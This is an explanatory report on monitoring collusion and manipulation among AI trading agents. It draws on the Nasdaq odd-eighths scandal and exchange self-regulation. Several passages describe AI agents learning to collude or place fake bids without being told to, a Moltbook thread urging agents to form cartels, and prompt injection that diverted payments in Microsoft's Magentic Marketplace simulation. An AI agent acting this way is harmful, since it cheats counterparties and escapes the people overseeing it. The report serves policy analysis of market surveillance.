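# Who should monitor collusion and abuse when AI agents trade directly with each other

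## The question, the market designs and the possible monitors

Market surveillance means watching orders, trades and messages for signs that traders have fixed prices or faked demand. In financial markets, brokers, exchanges, industry bodies and public regulators share this work, under rules that lawmakers wrote for human traders and for programs whose logic a person had set down in advance. Those rules fit AI agents less well. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, such as trades, with little or no human approval of each step. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for, and its deployer is the organisation that sets it to work and can change or stop it. When agents trade directly with each other, a monitor still has to watch the market for abuse, and it is not obvious who that should be.

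The sale of a broken folding bike shows the difficulty. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long market in which agents built on its Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65 without consulting either human. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel with the same people and goods. In one of them, a smaller and weaker model acted for the seller and sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

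The parties to the trade could not see the $27 gap. Across the experiment, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller of the same item and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Participants still rated the two models' deals as equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale.

Nobody cheated in that market, but cheating would have been just as hard to notice. A lab-grown ruby sold there for $65 after several interested agents bid it up from $60. If one of those bidders had secretly worked for the seller, the buyer's agent would have read the same messages and the buyer would have paid the same price. The seller might not have known either, if the agent had come up with the scheme by itself. Anthropic could measure the difference between its models only because it had four copies of one market to compare. A monitor of a real market has no such copies, so it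 must work out a competitive benchmark, which is the price or profit to expect if each trader acted only for itself.

### The same bike in three markets

How much a monitor has to work with depends on how the market handles the trade.

In a dealer market, customers trade with dealers, who quote prices and buy and sell on their own account. The seller's agent might sell the bike to a dealer for $50, and the buyer's agent might buy it from the dealer for $65. The two agents never communicate, so each deployer has a record of only one half of the trade, while the dealer knows both customers and both prices. The dealer keeps the $15 difference as income, so the party with the best records also has the most direct interest in the price. If all bike dealers agreed to keep that margin at $15, a customer comparing their quotes would see nothing unusual.

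A venue is an exchange or platform that matches buyers and sellers under its own rules, without ever owning the goods. Its log records every listing, offer, withdrawn offer and completed sale, along with the time and the account. Some venues also record the traders' conversations. Traders on a stock exchange can talk by telephone or chat without the exchange seeing it, but Project Deal ran in channels on Slack, a workplace messaging program, so Anthropic had the haggling as well as the prices. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built, agents can only search, send text, propose an order, pay and fetch their messages, and all of these actions pass through one central server (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). That record is about as full as a monitor could want, but it covers only one venue, so if an agent trades in two places, each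 log shows only part of its pattern.

In a peer-to-peer market, traders deal directly with each other, with no dealer between them and no operator that must approve a trade. The two agents find each other, bargain over a private channel, and the buyer's agent pays. Each deployer may keep its own agent's log, but no third party has to keep a record. If the payment goes over a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read, the ledger shows that one address sent another $65. It does not show what the agents wrote to each other or who controls the addresses, so one owner trading between two addresses looks the same as two separate traders.

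These records also differ in how far a reviewer can trust them. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, ranks the agent's own explanation lowest. The firm's internal logs of orders, tool use and memory come next, followed by tests that rerun the decision or inspect the model. Records from an exchange, a broker or a blockchain, which the agent cannot alter, rank highest. In the survey's invented example, the agent's count is 3,000 shares bought, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. Dealers and venues produce records of the highest grade in the normal course of business. When two agents bargain privately, the only records are logs kept by the parties themselves and, at best, a public record of the payment.

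### Collusion and manipulation

Four kinds of conduct matter here, and the bike will serve for all of them.

- Explicit collusion: rivals agree, by communicating, to limit competition. Two agents with bikes to sell message each other and settle on asking no less than $65.
- Tacit collusion: rivals keep prices above the competitive level by reacting to each other, without any agreement. Each agent has learned that the other matches any price cut within minutes, so neither cuts, though both could sell at $45 and still gain.
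- Manipulation: trading or messaging meant to create a false price or a false impression of demand. The seller's agent has an accomplice post a bid of $80 and withdraw it once a real buyer has raised its offer.
- A wash trade, one form of manipulation: the same party is on both sides of a trade made to fake activity. The seller's agent "sells" the bike to its owner's second account for $90, so that the next buyer finds $90 as the last price.

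Each of these practices leaves evidence in a different record. Explicit collusion shows up in messages, if anyone kept them. A withdrawn bid appears in a venue's order log but not in a list of completed sales. A wash trade looks like an ordinary trade until someone links both accounts to the same owner. Tacit collusion may leave evidence only in prices. The usual tool for detecting it is a screen, a statistical test that flags patterns in prices or trades that are unlikely under competition. A flagged pattern is a reason to investigate but not proof of collusion, because a shared rise in costs can also move every seller's price together.

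### Why agreement and intent fit learning software badly

Competition law in most places punishes the first of these and largely leaves the second alone, because a shop that watches the price across the street and responds is doing what competition requires, and no court could draft a workable order telling it to stop looking. Liability therefore depends on how the high price came about. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 requires a contract, combination or conspiracy; EU and UK law require an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser coordination that normally involves some contact between rivals. This works tolerably well with human traders, since people who want to hold a price up together usually have to talk about it, which creates witnesses.

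The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), drawing on the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, sorts collusion through software into four types, with the legal case against each weaker than the last. In the first, software carries out a cartel that humans have already agreed. For example, two sellers of posters on Amazon's UK site agreed not to undercut each other and used repricing software to carry out the agreement. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) readily found an infringement in 2016. In the second type, known as "hub and spoke", competitors hand their decisions to one common tool. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that travel agents using a booking system that capped discounts could be liable if they knew of the cap and had not publicly distanced themselves from it. In the third type, firms each instruct their own agent to watch rivals' prices and respond.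 In the fourth, agents pursuing a goal such as profit discover for themselves that colluding helps them achieve it.

The last two may involve no agreement. In a 2021 paper quoted by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the CMA called it "as yet unclear" whether authorities could object to autonomous tacit collusion where rivals had no direct contact and no meeting of minds. The CMA was also unsure about some hub-and-spoke cases, although the law firm considers responsibility in such cases fairly straightforward. This matters for AI agents because a great many of them run on a handful of models, and a shared model might count as the hub.

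A legal case against collusion is easier to make when the agents talk to each other. In February 2026 a thread titled "Stop Building Tools. Start Building Cartels" appeared on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had opened at the end of January. Its author proposed that agents trade upvotes and then launch a token together, and hundreds of comments followed within days. The scheme concerned forum points and a token, not the price of any existing good, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports no resulting cartel. The firm says such a thread is communication between rivals. It thinks authorities could hold the humans behind the agents responsible for failing to build in safeguards. That would be new, but not far from existing case law on exchanges of sensitive information.

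Manipulation raises a parallel problem with intent. US securities law forbids wash trades made to create a misleading appearance of activity, and US commodities law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade goes through. Investigators have usually proved intent from a trader's chat messages or from the code of a program written to manipulate the market. The legal scholar Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. Such an agent might learn that fake bids help, even though the user never asked for them and nobody wrote them into its code. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation removes part of this difficulty by defining manipulation largely by its effect on the market, but it does not specify which of the people around an agent should have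 noticed the manipulation.

Ren and colleagues explain why an agent's own account of its trades is weak evidence for an investigator. Older surveillance rules assumed that a trading program's logic is written down, that its only memory is the firm's reconciled books, and that a tested version keeps behaving the same way. A language-model agent gives a free-text reason that may not be the real one. It also carries beliefs from one session to the next and may decide differently on identical inputs, and the vendor may update the underlying model. The exchange's audit trail still records what the agent ordered, but investigators need another source for the reason.

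### Where agents trade today

Most of this is still small, though less so than a year ago. Crypto firms have moved earliest. On 11 February 2026 the exchange Coinbase launched "Agentic Wallets", which let users give an agent the means to spend, earn and trade by itself, as PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* reports. According to *CDP Agentic Wallet*, in the documentation for Coinbase's blockchain network, Base, such an agent can swap one token for another, search a marketplace for services, pay for them, and set up a paid service that charges other agents. That comes close to the peer-to-peer case, except that the user signs in through an email address, so the wallet's provider may hold a clue to identity that the public ledger lacks.

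The two marketplaces already described are experiments. Project Deal involved real goods and real money, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000, but the participants were volunteers and colleagues who had little reason to cheat. Magentic Marketplace is a simulation with invented restaurants and building contractors, typically 100 customers and 300 businesses, and it included dishonest sellers. Microsoft's summary, *Magentic Marketplace*, reports that fake popularity claims and fake credentials moved payments towards the dishonest seller when two of the smaller models did the buying. Prompt injection, planting text that poses as an instruction to the agent, diverted every payment from three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the attacks. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are dated. The differences between them matter more, because agents of very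 different quality will share the same markets. Bansal and colleagues also found that every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made response speed worth 10 to 30 times as much as quality and would let a seller gain an advantage without deceiving anyone.

In mainstream finance, professional traders think that agents doing their job are "a long way off", St. Clair (2026) reported in November in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*. They cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an interest in saying so, but their view is plausible for large institutional trades, which often depend on who trusts whom. Retail trading has moved faster. In September the brokerage Robinhood began to offer trading agents to millions of customers, who can choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to *Robinhood just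 rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). A brokerage customer's agent does not normally bargain with another customer's agent. Its orders go through the broker to market makers and exchanges, so existing records and monitors cover them, at least in principle.

### Who could do the watching

Several parties in the Robinhood case could act as monitors. The customer is the principal, Robinhood runs the service, an AI company supplies the model, and market makers, exchanges and regulators are also involved. In general, there are six candidates.

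- The deployer can read its own agent's instructions, messages and logs, and can switch the agent off at once. It sees little of the other side, and collusion that raises its agent's profits raises its own.
- The dealer or venue holds records of both sides of each trade it handles. It also lives on trading, and heavy traders are its best customers.
- A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is an industry body or exchange that writes and enforces rules for its own members under a public regulator. It can combine the records of many firms, and those firms pay for it.
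- An independent monitor is a specialist with no trades of its own, appointed to watch one market. It depends on others for its data and often for its powers.
- A public regulator can compel people to hand over records and can punish them. It tends to arrive late and to know the market less well than those who run it.
- The model developer may be able to see its model at work for many deployers at once, and can train the model to refuse certain conduct. The same deployers are its customers.

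This list deliberately omits the principal, whoever delegates the task to the agent. Kolt argues that the usual remedy, having the principal monitor the agent, may fail when nobody can interpret the agent's decisions and it acts at great speed and scale. In a mild example from Project Deal, some sellers did not notice that their agents were weaker.

Four questions help to choose among the six.

1. What can the monitor see? Prices alone will support a screen. To catch a faked bid it needs orders, and to catch an agreement it needs messages.
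2. What does it gain or lose by looking? A monitor that earns money from the conduct, or from the people who engage in it, has a reason to look away even when its data are excellent.
3. Can it tie the conduct to a responsible person? An account number or a blockchain address is not yet a person, and where several agents work together it can be hard to say even which of them went wrong. On one benchmark of failed multi-agent runs that Ren and colleagues cite, the best method picked out the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.
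4. What can it do about it? A deployer can stop one agent, a venue can close an account or cancel a trade, and a regulator can fine a firm. In a peer-to-peer market a monitor may see the abuse clearly and have nobody to suspend, since the traders never needed anyone's permission to trade.

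## Nasdaq in the 1990s: dealers policed by their own association

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), a self-regulatory organisation dating from 1939, monitored the Nasdaq stock market in the early 1990s and had almost everything it needed to do so. It owned the computer system on which dealers posted their prices, received their quotes and trade reports, knew which firm had sent each one, and could discipline any firm that broke its rules. But the firms it regulated held the majority on its board, and those that dealt in Nasdaq stocks filled its most important committees. For years the dealers kept to an unwritten rule that made trading more expensive for the public. The NASD knew the main facts by 1990 but did not investigate.

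### How the missing eighths raised prices

A Nasdaq dealer, or market maker, posted a bid, the price at which it would buy a stock, and an ask, the price at which it would sell. For stocks worth $10 or more, prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. In its case against 24 dealers, *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), the Department of Justice gave the example of three dealers in one stock.

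| Dealer | Bid | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $19.50 | $20.25 |
| 2 | $19.75 | $20.50 |
| 3 | $20.00 | $20.75 |

Each dealer's own bid and ask are 75 cents apart, which is its "dealer spread". The best bid from any dealer on the screen is $20.00 and the best ask is $20.25, so the gap between them, the "inside spread", is 25 cents.

Customers with small orders normally paid the full inside spread, because the dealer that received an order filled it at the best prices on the screen, even if its own quotes were worse. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, analysed more than 10 million trades for its 1996 report on the NASD. It found that in May 1994, over 90% of customer trades of fewer than 1,000 shares went through at exactly the best quotes. Dealers therefore had a strong interest in their rivals' quotes. If Dealer 3 raised its bid to $20.125, Dealers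 1 and 2 would also have to pay their own customers an eighth of a dollar more.

The unwritten rule discouraged Dealer 3 from doing so. A dealer whose own spread in a stock was 75 cents or more moved its quotes only in even eighths, so its prices ended in .00, .25, .50 or .75. Any two such prices differ by a multiple of 25 cents, so the inside spread could not narrow to 12.5 cents. Under the rule, a dealer could use odd eighths only if it first cut its own spread below 75 cents. A tighter spread was riskier because it made the dealer more likely to end up buying or selling stock when it did not want to.

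Suppose a customer buys 1,000 shares at $20.25 and immediately sells them at $20.00. The round trip costs $250. If the bid on the screen were an eighth higher, at $20.125, it would cost half as much, $125. Large institutions could often negotiate better prices, but they usually started from the prices on the screen.

### What two economists found in the quotes

The first public evidence came from two economists outside the industry. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, compared 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks with 100 on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Seventy of the Nasdaq stocks, including Apple and Lotus, had almost no odd-eighth quotes. Neither trading activity nor the other usual influences on spreads explained the difference. Christie and Schultz did not have the individual dealers' spreads, so they could not see the 75-cent trigger,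 but the missing quotes led them to raise the possibility that dealers were colluding tacitly.

Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. According to *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994), dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Dealers in Apple followed on the next trading day. In Apple and Microsoft, where individual dealers' quotes were available, virtually all the dealers switched together.

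Press coverage may not fully explain the change. On 24 May about a hundred traders had met NASD officials at the offices of the investment bank Bear Stearns, where the officials urged them to narrow their spreads before companies left for the NYSE. The president of a traders' association quoted the Christie and Schultz study there. Whichever event prompted the change, the cost of dealing in Microsoft had hardly halved overnight. But other researchers did not find the same sudden drop in the rest of the even-eighth stocks, so these four well-known stocks are a poor guide to how fast the whole market changed.

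### The innocent explanations

Quotes that cluster on quarters do not necessarily show collusion, because people like round numbers and traders may settle on coarse prices to save time in bargaining. The best evidence against this explanation for Nasdaq's quotes comes from Instinet, a private electronic market open to dealers, brokers and institutions but not to ordinary investors. The SEC found that the same dealers, quoting the same stocks, used odd and even eighths almost equally there. The typical trade was about as large as on Nasdaq, but Instinet quotes were anonymous and did not change the price that dealers owed to their retail customers. A preference for round numbers also fails to explain why dealers' habits changed so abruptly at a spread of 75 cents.

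Dealers said they had to keep spreads wide because a group of fast, active traders was exploiting them through Nasdaq's Small Order Execution System (SOES). The system filled small orders automatically at a dealer's posted price. Until January 1994, a dealer had to trade 5,000 shares through SOES before changing its quote. That month the NASD cut the amount to 1,000 shares, but spreads did not narrow.

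Order preferencing is a more serious rival explanation. Brokers sent customers' orders to a favoured dealer, often for a payment, on the understanding that the dealer would match the best price on the screen. A dealer who posted a better price might therefore attract very little extra business. Godek's *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (1996) attributes the missing eighths to preferencing and the economic characteristics of each stock, without collusion. *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns* (Kandel and Marx, 1997) also uses a formal model to show that competition between dealers need not push spreads down to cost when prices move in fixed steps. The SEC accepted that preferencing might weaken the incentive to compete. But if posting a better price gained a dealer so little, it is hard to see why other dealers tried to stop it.

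How much the dealers gained is harder to establish. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, followed 472 stocks that left Nasdaq for an exchange between 1983 and 1992. Spreads fell sharply after the move for stocks whose dealers had avoided odd-eighth quotes, with no comparable drop for the others. If the wide spreads had reflected the cost of dealing in those stocks, they should have stayed wide. Barclay consulted for the investors suing the dealers.

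Benston, an economist who had reviewed the collusion research for the NASD in 1995, wrote the main dissent, *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?* (2007). He extended the test to 1,044 moves and traced the difference to a few thinly traded stocks with spreads of $1.50 or more. He also pointed out that many of Barclay's comparison stocks already had the minimum spread of an eighth, so their spreads could not narrow. The *Journal of Financial Economics*, which had published Barclay, rejected Benston's paper.

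Benston's point about the minimum spread makes Barclay's comparison a shaky measure of the overcharge, but it does less to clear the dealers of collusion. Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, studied 67 stocks whose dealers began to use odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped using them. The switch often took no more than a day, and spreads changed dramatically with it. A stock's real trading costs rarely change that fast. Benston accepted that some dealers had tried to fix prices but doubted that they had succeeded, since more than 500 firms could start dealing in any Nasdaq stock at two days' notice.

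### What was on the tapes

To prove an agreement, investigators needed the dealers' conversations. Fourteen firms, including some of the largest, routinely taped all their traders' telephone calls to settle disputes. The Department of Justice listened to about 4,500 hours of the dealers' recordings and questioned more than 225 witnesses under oath.

Traders said the quoting rule was a professional custom at least 30 years old that they had learned from senior colleagues. Nobody could say how it began. The Nasdaq screen showed which dealer had posted each quote, so an offender was easy to find and could expect a call. "He's trading it in eighths and he's embarrassing your firm," one trader told another about a colleague. Rivals might refuse to trade with dealers who persisted, which hurt them because dealers rely on one another to buy stock they want to sell.

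The case falls between explicit and tacit collusion. The Department of Justice found no sign of an express agreement among all the dealers, but argued that a custom of unknown origin had become an agreement. Its evidence was the calls, the refusals to trade, the contrast with Instinet and the way quotes changed after the publicity. The SEC saw no need to decide whether the dealers had explicitly colluded, since the practice harmed investors either way. The antitrust case would have been far weaker if every dealer had followed the custom silently. Under the settlement, parallel conduct alone could not count as a violation.

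The investigators also found manipulation that a study of eighths would have missed. On 17 June 1994 a dealer was bidding $18.25 for shares in the power company AES. A second dealer, who had a customer's order to sell, phoned to ask the first to lower its bid. The first dealer dropped to $18.00, and the second bought 8,000 shares from the customer at that price, which cost the customer $2,000. On the screen this looked like an ordinary change of quote. Other dealers agreed to delay their trade reports so that a customer would not see the better price they had just given each other.

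### What the association knew, and who sat on its committees

The NASD first encountered the problem as a commercial one. In August 1989 the NYSE wrote to a Nasdaq-listed company, saying that spreads were wider on Nasdaq and urging it to move its listing. The NASD's Trading Committee discussed the letter on 27 June 1990. One member described the quoting custom as an "ethic", and two others said that anyone who narrowed a spread could expect telephone calls. The committee decided that this was an internal matter for the Security Traders Association of New York, a trade body. The year before, that association had told members in its newsletter that breaking the custom was unethical, printing "unethical" in capitals.

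In 1992 a senior NASD executive looked into why the average spread had widened from 22.6 cents in early 1989 to 36.9 cents in May 1992. He reported that dealers put pressure on anyone who tried to narrow spreads, and he recommended that the NASD protect such firms from harassment. The senior managers who received his memo did not open an investigation. A year later *Forbes* magazine described the complaining calls, and the same executive told his superiors he believed the account. When Christie and Schultz published their findings, the NASD issued denials and paid for research to discredit them. One contract with an outside economist gave the NASD the right to block publication for $1,000.

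The SEC gave two main reasons for this inaction. The NASD saw wide spreads as a weakness in its competition with the NYSE, when it should have been asking whether its members were breaking the law. And the people who would have had to order an investigation were largely dealers. Dealers made up most of the Trading Committee, which proposed the trading rules, and most of the Market Surveillance Committee, which decided whether staff could bring a case. A 1995 review led by former senator Warren Rudman called the Trading Committee "quite literally, a traders' committee, and more importantly, a dealers' committee". The subcommittee that examined the spreads in 1992 consisted entirely of representatives of leading dealers. District committees of member firms approved charges, judged cases and admitted new members, and in New York most committee members came from dealer firms.

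Dealers disagreed about the custom. According to notes of the 1990 meeting, a small dealer's representative complained that big firms telephoned him when he narrowed a spread. He thought the custom had no place in the 1990s. The association heard this complaint from a dealer affected by the practice, but still declined to handle the matter.

The NASD could be an active enforcer, and it ran special sweeps of the brokers whose customers used SOES, whom the dealers disliked. But when those brokers filed several thousand complaints in 1994 that dealers had refused to honour their own posted prices, an NASD committee threw out the large majority. The NASD brought six formal cases for this offence in the four years to 1994 against firms that also belonged to the NYSE, a group that included the larger firms. It brought 13 in 1995, after learning that the SEC was worried about the problem.

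The SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market. It had little choice, because a 1963 official study had already described dealers who set wide spreads by committee and shut out those who did not cooperate.

### The remedies

Two settlements followed in the summer of 1996, both without any admission of wrongdoing. In the first, the 24 dealers promised the Department of Justice not to agree on quotes or harass firms that narrowed a spread. Each firm also had to appoint a compliance officer to record and review its traders' calls for at least 3.5% of trading hours, up to 70 hours a week, without telling traders when. The officer had ten business days to hand over any suspicious call. Government lawyers could visit unannounced, listen in, or order a firm to tape a particular trader secretly. The Department expected this to produce 35,000 to 40,000 hours of recordings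 a year and to occupy about 30 full-time staff, for up to five years.

The Department had also considered having the court appoint an independent monitor at the dealers' expense. It dropped the idea because it could not find a fair way to divide the cost, and because many dealers objected to a fourth overseer besides the SEC, the NASD and the Department. The firms therefore monitored their own traders, but a public authority could check both the traders and the firms' monitoring. That is a much stronger arrangement than letting a dealer decide whether a call is worth reporting.

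Before its settlement with the SEC, the NASD had already split its work between two subsidiaries, NASD Regulation for supervision and another company for the market, under a plan the SEC temporarily approved in April 1996. People from outside the industry made up half of each subsidiary's board and a majority of the parent's. The settlement then removed dealers' power to veto charges, put professional hearing officers in charge of disciplinary cases, and gave staff independence in regulatory decisions. The NASD also committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement, including an audit trail that would follow each order from arrival to execution.

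The SEC also introduced new order-handling rules, which it proposed in 1995 and began to phase in from January 1997. If a customer offered to buy at a better price than the dealer's own bid, the dealer now had to show that offer on the screen. Dealers who posted better prices on systems such as Instinet had to make them available to the public. An investor could now put an odd eighth on the screen, and no dealer could shame that investor into withdrawing it. The rules also brought anonymous quotes from electronic networks into public view. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) predicted that anonymous quotes would use odd price steps more often than quotes carrying a dealer's name, since nobody could retaliate against the sender, and they found evidence for this. Publishing dealers' names had let customers see who was quoting, but it had also helped dealers find and punish rivals who cut prices.

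Spreads had already fallen substantially before any of these measures could take effect. In 224 of the most heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, the Department of Justice found that the average inside spread fell from 44 cents in December 1993 to 32 cents in March 1996. The share of these stocks in which dealers avoided odd eighths almost completely fell from nearly 70% before the study became public to about 15% by March 1996. Other influences on spreads may have changed over those two years, so the whole fall in spreads can't be attributed to the end of overcharging. But it happened while the dealers faced bad publicity, lawsuits and two federal investigations, and before their association had reformed.

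### Good records in the wrong hands

The dealers knew about the custom long before any economist did, and their association had written evidence of it two years before Christie and Schultz published. The outsiders had no stake in the answer. They could use quote data to find the pattern and announce it, but they could not prove an agreement or catch the AES trade. That required the dealers' tapes and a public authority with the power to demand them. In a dealer market for AI agents, published quotes would let outsiders look for a pattern in the same way, and a duty to keep the agents' messages would give investigators records to examine once a pattern was found.

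Taking surveillance away from the industry would not remove the industry's influence over it. The legal scholar Pritchard argues in *Self-Regulation and Securities Markets* (2003) that firms able to sway an exchange will lobby a government just as hard, and that a market's owners have good reason to deter fraud because it drives traders away. The NASD did respond to that kind of pressure. It pleaded with dealers for narrower spreads because it feared losing companies to the NYSE, but that fear never led it to investigate the dealers.

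*Stock Exchanges at the Crossroads* (Fleckner, 2006) proposes separating a market's regulatory arm from its business, on the old maxim that nobody should judge their own cause. The NASD later went a long way toward that separation. It sold its stake in Nasdaq, which won approval as an exchange in its own right in January 2006. In July 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the NYSE that supervised member firms to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

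FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation overseen by the SEC. It examines brokerage firms, watches trading across many markets, partly under contract to the exchanges, and can fine firms or bar people from the industry. It has no stock exchange to promote. Its by-laws give public members more board seats than industry members, but firms still elect some of the governors and pay most of the costs through fees. People from the industry also sit on disciplinary panels, beside a professional hearing officer. FINRA's authority reaches only its member firms and the people who work for them. That includes a broker whose customers trade through AI agents, but generally not two agents that swap tokens from their own wallets without a broker.

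## US stock exchanges: what a venue gains and loses by watching its traders

A stock exchange benefits less than a dealer when a customer gets a bad price, because it does not keep the overpayment. But it depends on fees from its busiest traders, who can send their orders to a rival in a fraction of a second. An exchange that polices these traders pays for the work and may lose some of their business, while much of the benefit goes to investors who trade elsewhere.

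### From an alert to a penalty

Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares priced at about $20. It posts orders to buy 50,000 shares at $19.98. Other traders take these as a sign of strong demand, and one of them pays $20.05 for the 1,000 shares. The seller then cancels its buy orders. Only the exchange's order record shows the canceled orders.

Software searches that record for suspicious patterns and alerts the exchange's staff. *Global Market Surveillance* (Cumming and Johan, 2006), a survey of surveillance departments around the world, explains that the software must be set to the normal range of prices and volumes for each product, or staff will waste time on false alarms. Staff must also be able to replay every order and identify the trader behind it. If the pattern still looks wrong, they ask the brokerage for its records and an explanation. The exchange can then reprimand, fine or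 expel a member, or refer the case to the SEC.

Section 6 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires each US exchange, as a self-regulatory organization (SRO), to see that its members obey its own rules and the securities laws, including the bans on fraud and manipulation. In return, courts have largely shielded exchanges from investors' lawsuits over their regulatory work. *Oversight Failure in Securities Markets* (Yadav 2019) describes a recent limit on that immunity. Investors had sued several exchanges, including the NYSE and Nasdaq, for selling faster data and space near their servers to high-speed traders. A federal appeals court let the case proceed in 2017 because these were commercial products, not regulation.

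### The case for trusting exchanges

Exchanges disciplined their members before federal law required it. Oesterle (2000) counts 21 US exchanges before 1934, all controlled by their members. Each had some kind of disciplinary system, partly to build a good reputation among traders.

The legal scholar Paul Mahoney argues in *The Exchange as Regulator* (1997) that competition gives exchanges strong reasons to adopt rules against manipulation, because investors value those rules and exchanges want their business. He finds serious deficiencies in the evidence behind 1930s policymakers' belief that exchanges served their members at investors' expense. He also thinks that some exchange rules that look anticompetitive may instead have been meant to stop outsiders from free riding on the prices the exchange produced. He concludes that, on balance, exchanges were probably better regulators than government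 agencies and would be again.

Some evidence suggests that investors notice what an exchange does. Yadav cites a study of companies that Nasdaq notified for falling short of its governance standards. Their share prices fell, and most eventually fixed the problem. But those notices are public and concern listed companies. An investor cannot easily find out how many suspicious orders an exchange examined last month, let alone how many it missed. According to Cumming and Johan, surveillance departments have traditionally kept their work secret so as not to help manipulators. This secrecy is sensible, but it weakens Mahoney's argument, because investors can only reward good policing if they can recognise it. The NASD's failure to act on odd eighths also counts against his argument.

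### One venue pays and the others benefit

Mahoney's argument works best when one exchange handles most of the trading in a stock. The NYSE once handled about 80% of the trading in the shares it listed. Yadav reports that by 2019 the NYSE's group of exchanges handled about 24% of all US share trading and Nasdaq about 20%, while around 35% happened off exchanges. Regulators had encouraged this competition to lower the cost of trading.

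Some of the new competitors are alternative trading systems, often called dark pools, which match orders without having to publish them beforehand. There were about 40 when Yadav wrote. Section 6 does not apply to them. Their operators may set rules only for conduct on their own systems and can penalize traders only by excluding them.

Splitting the market among venues changes each venue's incentive to monitor. Suppose better surveillance would be worth $10 million a year to the whole market, but would cost one venue $3 million to run and $1 million in lost fees from traders who left to avoid it. The venue would gain only if more than $4 million of the benefit reached it, for example through investors trading there more.

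| Venue's share of the benefit | Benefit to the venue | Cost to the venue | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 million | $4 million | Loses $2 million, so does not monitor |
| 40% | $4 million | $4 million | Breaks even |
| 60% | $6 million | $4 million | Gains $2 million, so monitors |

The market as a whole gains at least $6 million net in every row of the table. A venue with a small market share still has no commercial reason to monitor its traders, and it can hope that a more diligent rival will do the monitoring.

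The table favors the venue because it assumes that the venue can see the abuse. Yadav describes a trader who places a series of sell orders on an exchange, which pushes the price down. The trader then buys in a dark pool, where prices follow the exchange's, and sells there once the price has recovered. The exchange sees some selling, and the dark pool sees a purchase followed by a sale. Neither record looks especially suspicious without the other. The two venues also compete for the same customers.

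The threat of expulsion is weaker too. When an outage stopped trading on the NYSE for four hours in July 2015, orders moved to other venues and the market hardly reacted. A trader expelled from one exchange can also move to those venues.

Exchanges also have reasons beyond the ordinary fee to keep their busiest customers happy. Many pay rebates to firms that post offers for others to accept. In Yadav's simplified example, one trader offers to buy 100 shares and another agrees to sell. The exchange charges the seller 50 cents, pays the buyer 30 cents for posting the offer, and keeps 20 cents. Exchanges need firms that post many offers, and they also sell data and technology to many of the same firms. Between 2010 and 2015, the main exchange groups' revenue from data and technology grew by 62%.

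Yadav's argument about incentives is persuasive, but she does not measure whether surveillance got worse as trading spread out. She also acknowledges in a footnote that consolidated venues have failed. The SEC fined the Chicago Board Options Exchange in 2013 for falling short as a regulator, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did not catch the brokerage MF Global mismanaging its clients' money. A venue that gets a large share of the benefit from monitoring has a reason to do it, but may still do it badly.

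### Making venues liable

Yadav doubts that moving trading back to a few large exchanges is a feasible remedy, because investors are used to having a choice of venues and research is divided on whether dark pools harm prices. She proposes making venues financially liable for neglect instead. Exchanges would lose their immunity, and dark pools would take on a similar duty to police their traders. A venue would pay for losses that a trader caused but could not cover, and it could also be liable for its own failings, such as poor systems or putting its business interests ahead of the public. In the example above, the venue with a 20% share would start monitoring once neglect exposed it to more than $2 million a year in expected damages.

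Some claims might be too large for a single venue, so all venues would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their trading volume and past record. The fund would first take what it could from the trader at fault, then from the venue where that trader was mainly active, and only then from the others. Since careful venues could be paying for careless ones, venues would have a reason to check on each other and share information.

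Yadav recognises that a common fund creates moral hazard, because a venue may take more risks if others will help pay for them. Her proposal therefore makes the most culpable venue pay first, and may require it to top up the fund afterwards. Other problems are harder to fix. A court would have to decide, with hindsight, which of thousands of alerts an exchange should have taken seriously. An exchange that kept careful records of dismissed alerts would be creating evidence for people suing it, so it might prefer software that raised fewer alerts. Small venues might close because they could not afford the risk, which would bring back some of the concentration that Yadav considers unrealistic. Damages would also be hard to calculate, since a faked order may cost thousands of investors a cent or two each.

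### When investors cannot judge the monitoring

Competition between venues could weaken enforcement even if a venue kept the full benefit of its surveillance. *Competition among Exchanges and Enforcement Policy* (Caglio and Pescatori, 2013) reaches this result with a theoretical model.

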